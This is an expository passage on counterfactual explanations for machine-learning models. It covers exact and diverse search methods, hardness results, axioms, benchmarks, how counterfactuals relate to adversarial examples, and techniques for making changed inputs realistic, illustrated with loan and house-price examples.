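Preparing a map makes little sense for a lender that retrains its model often or has few queries. Khouna, Emine and colleagues instead solve each case from scratch in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026). They use constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out values that cannot be part of any solution. Their program chooses between the income intervals that the thresholds create, rather than between exact incomes, because changing an income within an interval doesn't change the forest's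 output. Where trees contribute confidence scores instead of plain votes, its median time per answer was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. With plain votes, a solver for logical formulas was faster than both.

### Several answers at once

Even a provably closest counterfactual can mislead if it is the only one given. Karimi and colleagues describe a borrower, John, whose latest bill was $370 and who had paid $40. A model predicted that he would default. In one counterfactual, he paid $1,448 and his bill was almost the same. In another, he had no bill and paid $1,241. In a third, he had a graduate degree and no bill, and a payment of $390 was enough. If John saw only the first, he would conclude that he had to pay over $1,400 and would not learn that the model used his education.

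MACE produces further answers by forbidding exact repeats, a weak rule because an answer that differs by one dollar satisfies it. Russell's method forbids the kind of change that the previous answer made. For our loan applicant, the closest answer under scaled Manhattan distance is £20,000 more income. With income changes forbidden, the next answer is £10,000 more savings. If savings changes are forbidden too, closing her loan raises her score only to 2.4, which is not enough for approval, so the program drops the new restriction, finds the savings answer again and stops.

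DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), chooses all the answers together. In the form given by *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023), it looks for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ that minimise

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms are the penalties for missing the decision and for distance, averaged over the answers. K is a table of similarities between the answers, with 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)) in row i and column j. Its determinant, det(K), measures how spread out the answers are. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 when the answers are identical (s = 1) and approaches 1 as they move apart. In a larger set, one pair of duplicates makes the determinant 0.

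Compare two pairs of answers for our applicant. All of them bring her score to exactly 3, so we can ignore the loss. The last column uses DiCE's default weights, which *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives as 0.5 for distance and 1 for diversity:

| Pair of answers | Average distance from x | Determinant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 more income, or £19,000 more income and £500 more savings | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
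| £20,000 more income, or £10,000 more savings | 1.67 | 0.95 | −0.11 |

DiCE selects the lower total, so it gives her the choice between income and savings. If the diversity weight were below about 0.23, it would select the two near-duplicates instead. The weights, like the distance, are a matter of judgement.

Asking for several answers can also make some of them invalid, because the loss is only one term in the sum. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* reports that all of DiCE's answers were valid on two credit datasets, but as few as 68% were valid in some settings on hospital triage data. A program should therefore run the model on every answer before showing it.

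### Why some models are hard to search

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes/no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer, and NP is the class for which one can check a proposed proof of "yes". The question "Is there a counterfactual within distance k?" is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterfactual by running the model on it and measuring the distance. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem would mean that P = NP, which most experts believe is false.

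Artelt and colleagues gathered the known results on computing counterfactuals. Finding the closest counterfactual takes polynomial time for a decision tree, because a program can check every leaf in turn. The same holds for monotonic models, in which raising a feature can only push the decision in one direction, and for a single perceptron, a weighted sum with a threshold, like the linear lenders above. If the perceptron's features are all yes/no and the distance is the number of flips, a program can flip the most helpful features until the score crosses the threshold. But if flips add different amounts to the distance, this becomes the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so an integer solver is useful even for linear models.

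The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and for ensembles of perceptrons or of ReLU networks, and NP-hard for ensembles of trees. Combining models can thus make an easy problem hard, as in a forest, where the number of boxes multiplies as trees are added.

Artelt and colleagues prove that, for yes/no features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer unless P = NP. They use the penalty form from the previous section, which adds the squared miss to the weighted distance, and the result holds even if an approximate answer's total is allowed to be exponentially larger than the minimum. Their theorems cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees, and models that average the most similar past cases.

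The proof starts from 3-SAT, a famous NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "not A, or B, or not C", each with three parts. Artelt and colleagues turn the list into a neural network:

1. Each variable gets two inputs, one for "true" and one for "false".
2. Each clause gets a neuron that outputs 0 if the inputs satisfy the clause and a huge number M if they don't.
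3. Further neurons output M if any variable is both true and false.
4. The network adds up these outputs, so it outputs 0 only for a choice that satisfies every clause.

The task now is to start from an input of all zeros and find a counterfactual with an output of 0. With three variables there are six inputs, so a satisfying choice needs at most 6 flips. If one exists, an algorithm always within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum must return a counterfactual with a total change of at most 6,000. When M is 79, any input that breaks a clause requires a total change of at least 79² = 6,241, so the algorithm would have to return a satisfying choice. It would therefore solve 3-SAT. The same argument works for any larger factor, with a larger M.

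In this construction, the hard part is finding any valid input. Lenders rarely have that problem, since they have files from customers they approved. An earlier theorem by Lily Weng and colleagues, which Artelt and colleagues cite, shows that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of roughly ln n of the shortest Manhattan distance for a ReLU network with n neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

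These are all worst-case results, and they don't show that a typical credit model is hard to search. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) notes that mixed-integer programming is also NP-hard in general, but its solvers have improved enormously over fifty years. When Khouna and colleagues compared their constraint program with OCEAN, both proved the optimum for more than 99% of queries on forests of 100 trees. Most of the theory also assumes discrete features, and none of it covers causal counterfactuals. Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting reasonably good counterfactuals in many applications. They argue that the choice of model may have to be restricted where an optimal one is required.

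### What no method can promise

Faster computers would not remove every obstacle, because some desirable properties contradict each other. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, state nine such properties as axioms. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation |
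| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values that the input has |
| Coreness | It contains only values shared by every input with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | Replacing exactly these values with any others changes the decision |
| Novelty | It contains only values that the input lacks |
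| Strong validity | No input with these values gets the original decision |
| Weak validity | Putting these values into the input changes the decision |

They prove that seven combinations are impossible, including the combination of success, feasibility and sceptical validity. Their example is a classifier that chooses an outing with a friend. It chooses the beach in hot weather, the mountain in mild weather if the friend likes climbing or in freezing weather if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. Suppose it is freezing and she likes reading, so the classifier chooses the cinema. It would still choose the cinema if the weather were mild, if she preferred climbing, or if the weather were mild and she preferred skiing. No part of the input is therefore decisive in the sense of sceptical validity, and a method that requires sceptical validity cannot return an explanation.

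Amgoud and Cooper also show that the axioms yield five types of counterfactual. Two are necessary reasons ("if it had not been hot, we would not have gone to the beach"), and three are sufficient reasons ("if it had been mild, we would not have gone"). Nearly all existing methods, including every one that minimises a distance, produce the weakest type. A counterfactual of this type always exists, but it satisfies only two of the demanding axioms, novelty and weak validity. For example, "if she had liked skiing, we would have gone to the mountain" is true on the freezing day but not on a mild one.

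They argue that necessary reasons suit people better because such reasons are shorter, citing research in cognitive science but no test of their own. But necessary reasons would rarely help a refused borrower. Her income could be a necessary reason only if every other income led to an offer, but a lower income would usually lead to another refusal.

Checking that a counterfactual is the closest one is much harder than checking that it is valid. Amgoud and Cooper prove that, for a model written as a logical formula with yes/no features, checking that a counterfactual is the closest is co-NP-complete, because finding one closer counterfactual refutes the claim, but confirming it requires ruling out every possible closer one.

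### What benchmarks measure

For most models in use, the only evidence about a fast method is its performance on test cases. *RecourseBench* (2026) scores methods on the share of people for whom they find a valid answer, the answer's average Euclidean distance from the person's original data, the number of features changed, closeness to the training data, and running time. It first rescales each feature by its range, which extreme values can distort, as they can the standard deviation.

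In *CEL* (2026), another benchmark, most methods that treat each person separately reach perfect validity, so validity no longer distinguishes them. It still matters for methods that apply one set of changes to everyone, whose validity drops to 0.17 in one case on the Adult data. Methods that find changes for groups of similar people avoid much of that loss.

Average distance can mislead when it excludes the queries a method failed to answer. In the tests of counterfactual maps by Khouna and colleagues, Feature Tweaking found no valid answer for 63% of the queries on a credit dataset. Its average distance over the rest was 1.0, which made it look as good as the exact methods.

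*DASH* (2026) avoids this by counting a failure as an infinite distance. It compares ten methods on 9,000 queries to neural networks and reports how often each one returns a valid answer within 5% of the closest that any of them found. This standard is weaker than the proven minimum available for forests, since all ten may have missed a closer answer. The paper's own method, also called DASH, returned a valid answer on 99.4% of queries, compared with 33.1% for FAB. When both succeeded, FAB's answer was more often the closer one, so a lender with enough time could run both and keep the closer result.

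## How counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples

Computer scientists were already solving the counterfactual search problem to make models fail four years before Wachter and colleagues used it to explain decisions. An adversarial example is an input close to a genuine one, made so that the model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the idea for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choice. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the average change was as low as 0.062, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On some datasets, people could not see any difference.

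An altered image often fooled other networks too, even ones with a different architecture or different training data. Simple linear classifiers had the same weakness. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, looks for the nearest input with any other label. At each step it treats the model's score as linear, moves to where the decision boundary would be if that were true, and repeats until the label changes. If the model is linear, one step is enough.

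### The two objectives side by side

Szegedy and colleagues write r for the change to the image and l for the label they want:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

If we write x′ for x + r and y′ for l, this is the constrained problem that defines the closest counterfactual, with Euclidean distance as the distance measure and a limit on the pixel values. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty, as Wachter and colleagues later did, and minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

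| Part of the problem | Wachter and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual input x | A person's file | An image |
| Wanted output y′ | A score | A label |
| Penalty for missing it | Squared difference from the score | A loss function for the label |
| Distance | Manhattan, scaled feature by feature | Euclidean, unscaled |
| Weight | λ on the penalty, raised step by step | c on the distance, found by trial |
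| Limits on x′ | Range of the training data, in the diabetes experiment | Pixel values from 0 to 1 |

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* specifies the smallest c that still produces the new label. This must be a mistake, because c multiplies the distance, so a smaller c permits a larger change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner correctly describe the search as finding the c that gives the smallest distance. In their own attack, c multiplies the penalty instead of the distance.

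The table does not show whether the new output is correct. Szegedy and colleagues did not need to specify this because a change too small to see cannot turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so if the original label was right, any new one must be wrong. In a loan application, the new output may be correct, since an extra £15,000 of income may be a good reason to change the decision.

### Why attackers spread a change and explainers concentrate it

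Suppose a linear classifier scores images of 10,000 pixels, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an image falls 1 point short of the threshold. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 point. A single pixel would have to move by 100 to have the same effect, but its range is only 1.

| Change that closes the gap | Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance | Largest single change |
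|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 pixels by 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 pixels by 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| One pixel by 100 (impossible) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Euclidean distance and the largest single change both favour the first row, where nobody would notice the change. Manhattan distance ranks the rows equally here only because the weights are equal. If the weights differed, minimising it would push the pixels with the largest weights to their limits, leaving visible specks.

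The number of features makes this possible. The largest change to any single feature can be as small as the gap divided by the sum of the sizes of the weights. That sum is 100 for the image. The loan model has only three features, and for the applicant who scored 2 and needed 3, the sum was 1.65 in scaled units, so even the most evenly spread change added £9,100 to her income.

However, the choice of distance does not reliably show which field a method belongs to. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which has applications in cybersecurity, minimises Euclidean distance subject to a change of output, as DeepFool does. It prefers Euclidean distance because that measure encourages small changes across all features.

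### When the two searches give the same answer

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out when explanation methods and attacks coincide. They compared the penalty method of Wachter and colleagues with the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool. They also compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, with the NAE attack. Both C-CHVAE and NAE use a generator, a network that turns short codes into realistic records. Both methods search near the person's own code for another code that produces a record with the other decision.

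For a linear score and Euclidean distance, the first three methods all move the input along the list of weights w and differ only in how far they go. As before, m is the gap between the input's score and the target:

| Method | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues, with λ on the distance | m/(λ + ‖w‖²) · w |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | c · w, up to the boundary |
| DeepFool | −f(x)/‖w‖² · w |

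As λ shrinks towards zero, the first change approaches (m/‖w‖²)·w, the closest counterfactual. The Carlini–Wagner attack gives the same result when c is at least m/‖w‖². Its penalty drops to zero at the boundary, so a larger c doesn't move the input past it. DeepFool also gives this result when the target score is 0, because that is where it places the boundary. In their preprint, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave a different condition, λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), but it comes from an algebra error and would make λ negative for our lender. The published version uses λ → 0.

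One step of DeepFool on the loan applicant's scaled features therefore gives her closest counterfactual under scaled Euclidean distance, and this counterfactual changes all three of her figures.

When the conditions do not hold, the paper gives upper bounds on how far apart the solutions can be. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the bound is

‖ (m/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI ‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. The exact difference for a linear score is simpler: |m/(λ + ‖w‖²) − c| · ‖w‖. The bound can be much larger because it allows for directions at right angles to w, in which neither method moves. For our applicant, with scaled features and c set to match the closest counterfactual, the two compare as follows:

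| λ | Actual difference | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 98 |

The bound is therefore least informative where the methods agree most. The bound for C-CHVAE and NAE is also weak evidence that the two methods are similar. It adds the distances that the two searches travelled from the person's code and multiplies the sum by the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance. Any two points generated from codes that close to the person's code would satisfy it.

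The experiments are more telling. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran all the methods on people with unfavourable decisions in Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of 1,000 credit applications. No measured difference exceeded its bound, although for a linear model the proof already guarantees this. They present the distances themselves only in charts, but they also report rank correlations, where 1 means that two methods rank the changes to the features in the same order. Each cell gives the result for logistic regression, then for a neural network:

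| Explanation method and attack | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues, Carlini–Wagner | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.98 |
| Wachter and colleagues, DeepFool | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.91, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.97 |
| C-CHVAE, NAE | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Wachter and colleagues, NAE | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.57, 0.71 | 0.44, 0.71 |

Using a generator evidently matters more than whether a method was designed to explain or to attack. But the setup favoured agreement, because C-CHVAE and NAE shared one generator, every feature was free to change, and all the methods used Euclidean distance. With scaled Manhattan distance, the counterfactual for our applicant would have been £20,000 more income and no other change, which is very different from DeepFool's answer. The results show that methods from the two fields run the same search when they use the same distance,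 but don't settle whether they should use the same one.

Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers are tricking their own models when they issue counterfactual explanations. One cannot answer this from the mathematics, because the objective that these explanations share with adversarial examples does not distinguish a mistaken approval from a deserved one.

### A bad distance, or features without meaning?

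Wachter and colleagues welcomed this overlap because it gave them fast, well-tested algorithms. They described DeepFool's smallest change as "a counterfactual by a different name". In their view, the attacks make poor explanations because researchers chose unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many variables instead of altering a few. They also noted that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a counterfactual should come from a world that is possible as well as close. They thought more research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images.

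Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two searches are formally equivalent but reject both reasons for the difference in their results. Against the first, they cite an attack by Jiawei Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel was enough, for most images, to make the network give at least one other label. The change is as sparse as possible and people can see it, yet it explains nothing. Against the second, they point out that altered images still fool classifiers when printed and photographed, so such images can hardly be impossible.

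The one-pixel attack shows that sparsity is not enough to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. The photographs are a weaker reply, because they show only that adversarial images can exist once somebody has made them. Wachter and colleagues were concerned with whether an image resembles those that ordinarily occur, and Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance.

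Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the features mean to people. Applicants and patients understand features such as income, grades and body mass index, but telling someone that a slightly redder pixel would have turned a "building" into a "car" does not help them understand the decision. The search for a counterfactual treats pixels and incomes alike, so it does not distinguish meaningful features from meaningless ones. Browne and Swift suggest searching over a network's internal features instead. In an example they admit is contrived, an image would have been labeled "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But many neurons have no such clear meaning. Researchers found one that responded to cats and foxes but also to cars.

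Their account explains why nobody can describe a typical image attack in a useful sentence. It works less well for separating counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because a group of pixels can have a meaning even if the individual pixels have none. Freiesleben reproduces counterfactuals for handwritten digits in which a stroke at the lower left makes the difference between a six and a five. Anyone can see this stroke, though the model received only a grid of 28 × 28 grey values. Conversely, Vincent Ballet and colleagues attacked models that use tabular data, whose columns have clear meanings.

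### Showing a change or hiding it

Other researchers distinguish the two by their purpose. Verma and colleagues separate the terms because an attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while an explanation should make few changes, resemble real data and suggest something a person can do. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* similarly contrasts explanations, which inform people about the changes, with attacks, which try to hide them. Susanne Dandl and colleagues classify adversarial examples as counterfactuals meant to deceive.

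Researchers still often distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by their purpose. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) describes the two as closely related but with different goals, since people craft adversarial examples to jeopardise a model and counterfactuals to understand it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) looks at the results instead, and observes that attacks on undefended models often produce imperceptible noise rather than meaningful changes. The same attack can produce recognisable changes on a classifier trained to resist it.

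Researchers also increasingly use methods from one field for the purposes of the other. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) produces explanations by running an adversarial attack on the latent codes of an image generator. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses ideas from the training of attack-resistant models to train models whose counterfactuals are plausible and actionable.

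Freiesleben objects to defining the terms by purpose because purposes belong to the people who use an input. An attacker may want a realistic change because it is harder to detect, and someone may ask for a counterfactual in order to cheat. The same changed file would then be an explanation when one person uses it and an attack when another does. This definition is sensible for talking about explaining and attacking, but it does not help an engineer who has found a changed input and wants to know whether the model has a fault.

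### A classifier that is never wrong

Freiesleben therefore proposes definitions that do not depend on anyone's intentions. Each starts with an input x′ that receives a different output from x:

- x′ is a counterfactual if no other input with a different output is closer to x.
- x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within a chosen distance ε of x and the model's output for it is wrong.

An adversarial example must make the model give a wrong output, while a counterfactual's output may be right or wrong. The two also differ in how close they must be to the original input. A counterfactual has to be the nearest input that changes the model's output, whereas an adversarial example only has to be nearby.

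Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by imagining a classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake. For an image of a 3, the nearest image with a different label might be a 9 that looks rather like the 3. This 9 is a good counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it labels every altered image correctly.

Freiesleben's definition fits the reason people study adversarial examples, which is to find weaknesses in classifiers. DeepFool instead defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label. Under that definition, even a perfect classifier has many adversarial examples, so the term no longer identifies a weakness, and a security team could never remove them all from a classifier with more than one label.

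A search for the nearest input with another label doesn't check whether that label is wrong, yet it finds many errors in images. Freiesleben argues that this happens because the training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images from different classes are usually far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to lie outside the regions covered by the training data, where the model's labels are unreliable. Tables with a few columns are easier to cover with training data, and the relations between columns are simpler, so the model's label for a nearby counterfactual is more often correct.

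Not everyone attributes adversarial examples to unfamiliar regions. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that models use patterns that do predict the label but that people cannot see. If that is right, an invisible change that switches the label accurately shows what the model uses. The new label is still wrong by human standards, and the explanation is true but unintelligible, which again raises Browne and Swift's concern about meaning.

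### Near enough, or nearest?

A counterfactual explanation must use the nearest counterfactual so that it leaves out irrelevant changes. Suppose the lender would approve our applicant if her income were £20,000 higher. It would also approve a slightly more distant file with that higher income and her sex changed from female to male. If the lender showed her only this second file, she would think that her sex had counted against her, even if the model ignores it. Attackers don't need to avoid irrelevant changes, and they may even prefer to go well past the decision boundary, because a more distant adversarial example is more likely to fool other models.

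Because of this difference, a shortcut that works for attackers can produce poor explanations. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can build an imitation, attack that, and try the result on the real model. If the attack works, the quality of the imitation does not matter. But an explanation found on an imitation may be valid for the real model and still be far from the nearest counterfactual, so it could include changes that were not needed.

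Freiesleben rightly considers nearness the less important of the two distinctions. Few of the fast search methods can guarantee that their answers are the nearest, and methods that return several answers include more distant ones by design. If a counterfactual strictly had to be the nearest answer, much of what these methods produce would not qualify. Freiesleben accepts that such answers may still be relevant explanations.

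Correctness also affects how robustness can be judged. In image recognition, engineers can measure how robust a classifier is by how much they must alter an image before its label changes, because a label that changes after a small alteration is almost certainly wrong. Freiesleben warns against using counterfactuals in the same way for tabular data. An applicant who scores 2.99 at a lender with a threshold of 3 is very close to a different decision, but this doesn't mean the model is fragile, because any lender with a threshold will have applicants just below it.

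### Two invented pets

Freiesleben also describes a loan applicant who cheats. Her bank's model has learned that people with more pets tend to repay, perhaps because pets are expensive and their owners earn more. She claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. The bank could hardly check, since there are often no official records of who owns a fish or a bird.

Suppose our lender's model also gives 0.5 points per pet, and the scale for pets is 2, so that two pets count as one unit of change. Our applicant has no pets and still scores 2. Two pets would raise her score to exactly 3 at a distance of 1, which is less than the 1.33 for the £20,000 raise. Her closest counterfactual under scaled Manhattan distance is now "if you had owned two pets, you would have been offered the loan".

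Suppose that she would fail to repay, and that pets have no effect on whether anyone repays. Someone with the same finances and two pets would also fail to repay, so the model is wrong to approve the changed file. Because that file is the nearest one with a different decision and its output is wrong, it is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example, as long as ε is at least 1. Its features also mean something to people, so Browne and Swift would have to count it as an explanation. The explanation would be valuable because the applicant could complain that the lender judges people by their pets, and an engineer could remove the pets column. A dishonest applicant could also use it to get approved by lying about having two pets.

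The example also shows that fooling a model is different from lying to it. Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example depends on whether the model makes a mistake, regardless of whether the applicant is honest. If the applicant invents her pets but would have repaid the loan, the original refusal was the mistake and her lie corrected it, so there is no adversarial example. If she buys two parrots, reports them truthfully and later fails to repay, the lender has received the same file as when she lied and wrongly approved the loan, which makes her application an adversarial example.

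### Wrong by what standard?

All this assumes that a right answer exists. People can supply one for a photograph of a dog, but Browne and Swift argue that nobody can for many automated decisions. They distinguish predictions, which describe the world, from decisions that determine what happens. We can compare a predicted house price with the sale price, but when a loan is refused, the refusal itself is why the applicant has no loan. In such cases, they write, "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision".

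The first invented lender, which approved anyone with 100 points, fits this description if the points system is its policy. Approving an applicant with 100 points then cannot be a misclassification, because the rule requires it. Freiesleben's definition covers only inputs that have a true label, so this lender has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, like the perfect digit classifier. The lack of adversarial examples is not a strength of the lender's model, since the lender has not said what would count as a mistake.

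Browne and Swift overstate the point for most lenders, which train their models to predict who will repay. Repayment is an independent standard, but it is hard to check. The lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and only years later. It never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, let alone a hypothetical version of her with two pets. The changed file may therefore be an adversarial example without anyone being able to tell.

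A written lending policy is another standard. If a model imitates the decisions of staff who follow a manual, its errors are departures from that manual. If the manual never mentions pets, the approval is wrong even if the applicant would have repaid the loan. The same changed file can therefore be adversarial by the standard of the manual but not by the standard of repayment.

Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests using causes instead to define an adversarial example as a small change to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influences the output. This definition would cover the pets example even when no one yet knows who will repay. But it requires at least some knowledge of what causes repayment, which is hard to obtain, and he doubts that causal models suit individual pixels at all.

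Another difficulty with the proposal is that many legitimate signals are not causes. A missed payment two years ago may not help cause a default next year, and may matter only because both result from strained finances. A strict causal test would then class missed payments with pets, though few lenders would agree. Ballet and colleagues avoid the problem by relying on experts to judge which features are relevant to the decision, then attacking the remaining features. Their method needs no true labels or causal model, but the distinction between a fair reason and a trick then depends on which experts they ask.

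## Making the changed input realistic

The closest input on the other side of a decision boundary often describes something that does not exist. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a model that values a house at less than £500,000. Adding only bedrooms can raise the valuation above that figure, but the changed house still has the floor area of a cheaper one. For an image, the closest such input is usually the original with faint noise added.

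Suppose a model values a house, in thousands of pounds, at 2 × floor area in square metres + 70 × bedrooms. It values a house with 75 square metres and three bedrooms at 150 + 210 = 360, or £360,000. If 25 square metres and one bedroom each count as one unit of change, the closest counterfactual valued at £500,000 under Manhattan distance has two more bedrooms, at a distance of 2. "With five bedrooms, the house would have been worth £500,000" is true of the model, but hardly anyone sells a 75-square-metre house with five bedrooms, so the model could not have learned from its training data what such a house is worth.

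### Pulling the search towards real cases

One remedy is to add a penalty for inputs that do not resemble the data. The penalty can come from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on real cases rebuilds similar inputs well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the penalty. Van Looveren and Klaise found this penalty too weak because it measures whether an input resembles the data as a whole, not cases with the new label. In one of their examples, the search changed a handwritten 5 so that the model classified it as a 3, but it still looked like a 5.

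They therefore pull the search towards a prototype, a typical case with another label:

1. Run the model on a sample of real cases and sort them by the label it gives.
2. For each other label, find the few cases whose codes are closest to the input's code, and average those codes to get a prototype.
3. Pick the nearest prototype and add θ times the squared distance to it to the sum that the search minimises.

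For data with few features, the method can skip the codes and use a similar real case as the prototype. Suppose the prototype for our house has 125 square metres and four bedrooms, and θ is 1. Adding two bedrooms now gives a loss of 7, with 2 from the distance and 5 from the prototype term. Adding 37.5 square metres and one bedroom gives a lower loss of 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75, so the search returns this house, which the model values at £505,000.

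Van Looveren and Klaise tested versions of the sum on handwritten digits, generating 1,500 counterfactuals with each version. To measure realism, they trained a separate autoencoder on each digit. For each counterfactual, they divided the error of the new digit's autoencoder by the error of the original digit's autoencoder. A lower ratio means that the image looks more like the new digit.

| Terms in the sum | Seconds per counterfactual | Error ratio |
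|---|---|---|
| Label and distance | 13.1 | 1.56 |
| Label, distance and autoencoder | 8.4 | 1.36 |
| Label, distance and prototype | 3.1 | 1.16 |
| Distance and prototype | 1.9 | 1.10 |

The prototype helped more than the autoencoder and also made the search faster. But every ratio was still above 1, so even the best version's images were, on average, slightly easier to rebuild as the original digit. On a set of breast tumour measurements, the prototype lowered the ratio from 2.07 to 0.94.

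Prototypes make counterfactuals less sparse, which is sometimes an improvement. For example, the tumour data include both the average and the largest radius of the cell nuclei, and a realistic change usually affects both. But a prototype can itself be unrealistic because it is an average. If the nearest expensive houses include city flats and country cottages, the prototype may resemble neither.

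### Paths through well-populated regions

A realistic counterfactual may still be separated from the original input by a region with no data. *FACE* (2019), by Poyiadzi and colleagues, describes a method that takes into account the path between the two. As *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) explains, the method links training records into a network, removes links that break the user's conditions, and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path to a record with the desired decision. Each link's weight in this search is its length multiplied by a factor that rises as the data around it become sparser.

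Suppose the housing data contain one odd conversion with five bedrooms in 75 square metres, and many houses with four bedrooms in 125 square metres. The conversion is 2 units away, across a region where the data density is 0.02. The nearest of the ordinary houses is 3 units away, through regions with a density of 0.3. If the factor is 1 divided by the density, the weighted distance is 2/0.02 = 100 to the conversion and 3/0.3 = 10 to the ordinary house. FACE returns the ordinary house, even though it is further away.

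In principle, the program adds up a penalty for low density along the whole link, but according to *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), it often checks the density only at the midpoint. A long link can therefore cross empty regions on either side of the midpoint without a penalty. Short links reduce this risk. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that one way of linking all records within a fixed distance of each other gave the most feasible counterfactuals.

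FACE can return only records already in the data, so its answers may be further from the original input than necessary. A lender using it could also show an applicant another customer's file. One common implementation stores a table with an entry for every pair of records, or ten billion entries for 100,000 records. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* dealt with this by using only a fraction of the data, which leaves fewer answers to choose from.

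### Searching with a generator

A generator can produce realistic records that are not in the data. REVISE, a method by Shalmali Joshi and colleagues, searches over a generator's codes, as C-CHVAE does. Its generator is a decoder g, the part of an autoencoder that rebuilds a record from its code z, and it solves this problem:

minimise over z: loss(f(g(z)), y′) + λ d(g(z), x)

If the decoder has learned how floor area relates to the number of bedrooms, no code will produce five bedrooms in 75 square metres. But an inaccurate decoder can distort the explanation. If self-employed applicants are rare in a lender's data, for instance, the decoder may rebuild one as a more typical employee, and the explanation would then include changes that have nothing to do with the loan decision.

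### Turning an attack on an image into a visible change

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, offer another way to keep images realistic. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use one as a filter between an adversarial attack and the classifier. Their method, ACE, works as follows:

1. Add a little noise to the image and let the diffusion model remove it. This also removes faint patterns but keeps the visible content.
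2. Run the classifier on the filtered image and compute how each pixel of the unfiltered image affects the result. Adjust the pixels as an attacker would, and repeat 50 times.
3. Mark the regions that changed most, restore the rest from the original, and use the diffusion model to blend the two.

A filter removes faint noise before it reaches the classifier, so attacks that rely on such noise fail and the search has to make larger, visible changes. The last step undoes side effects, such as a new hairstyle when only the smile needed to change.

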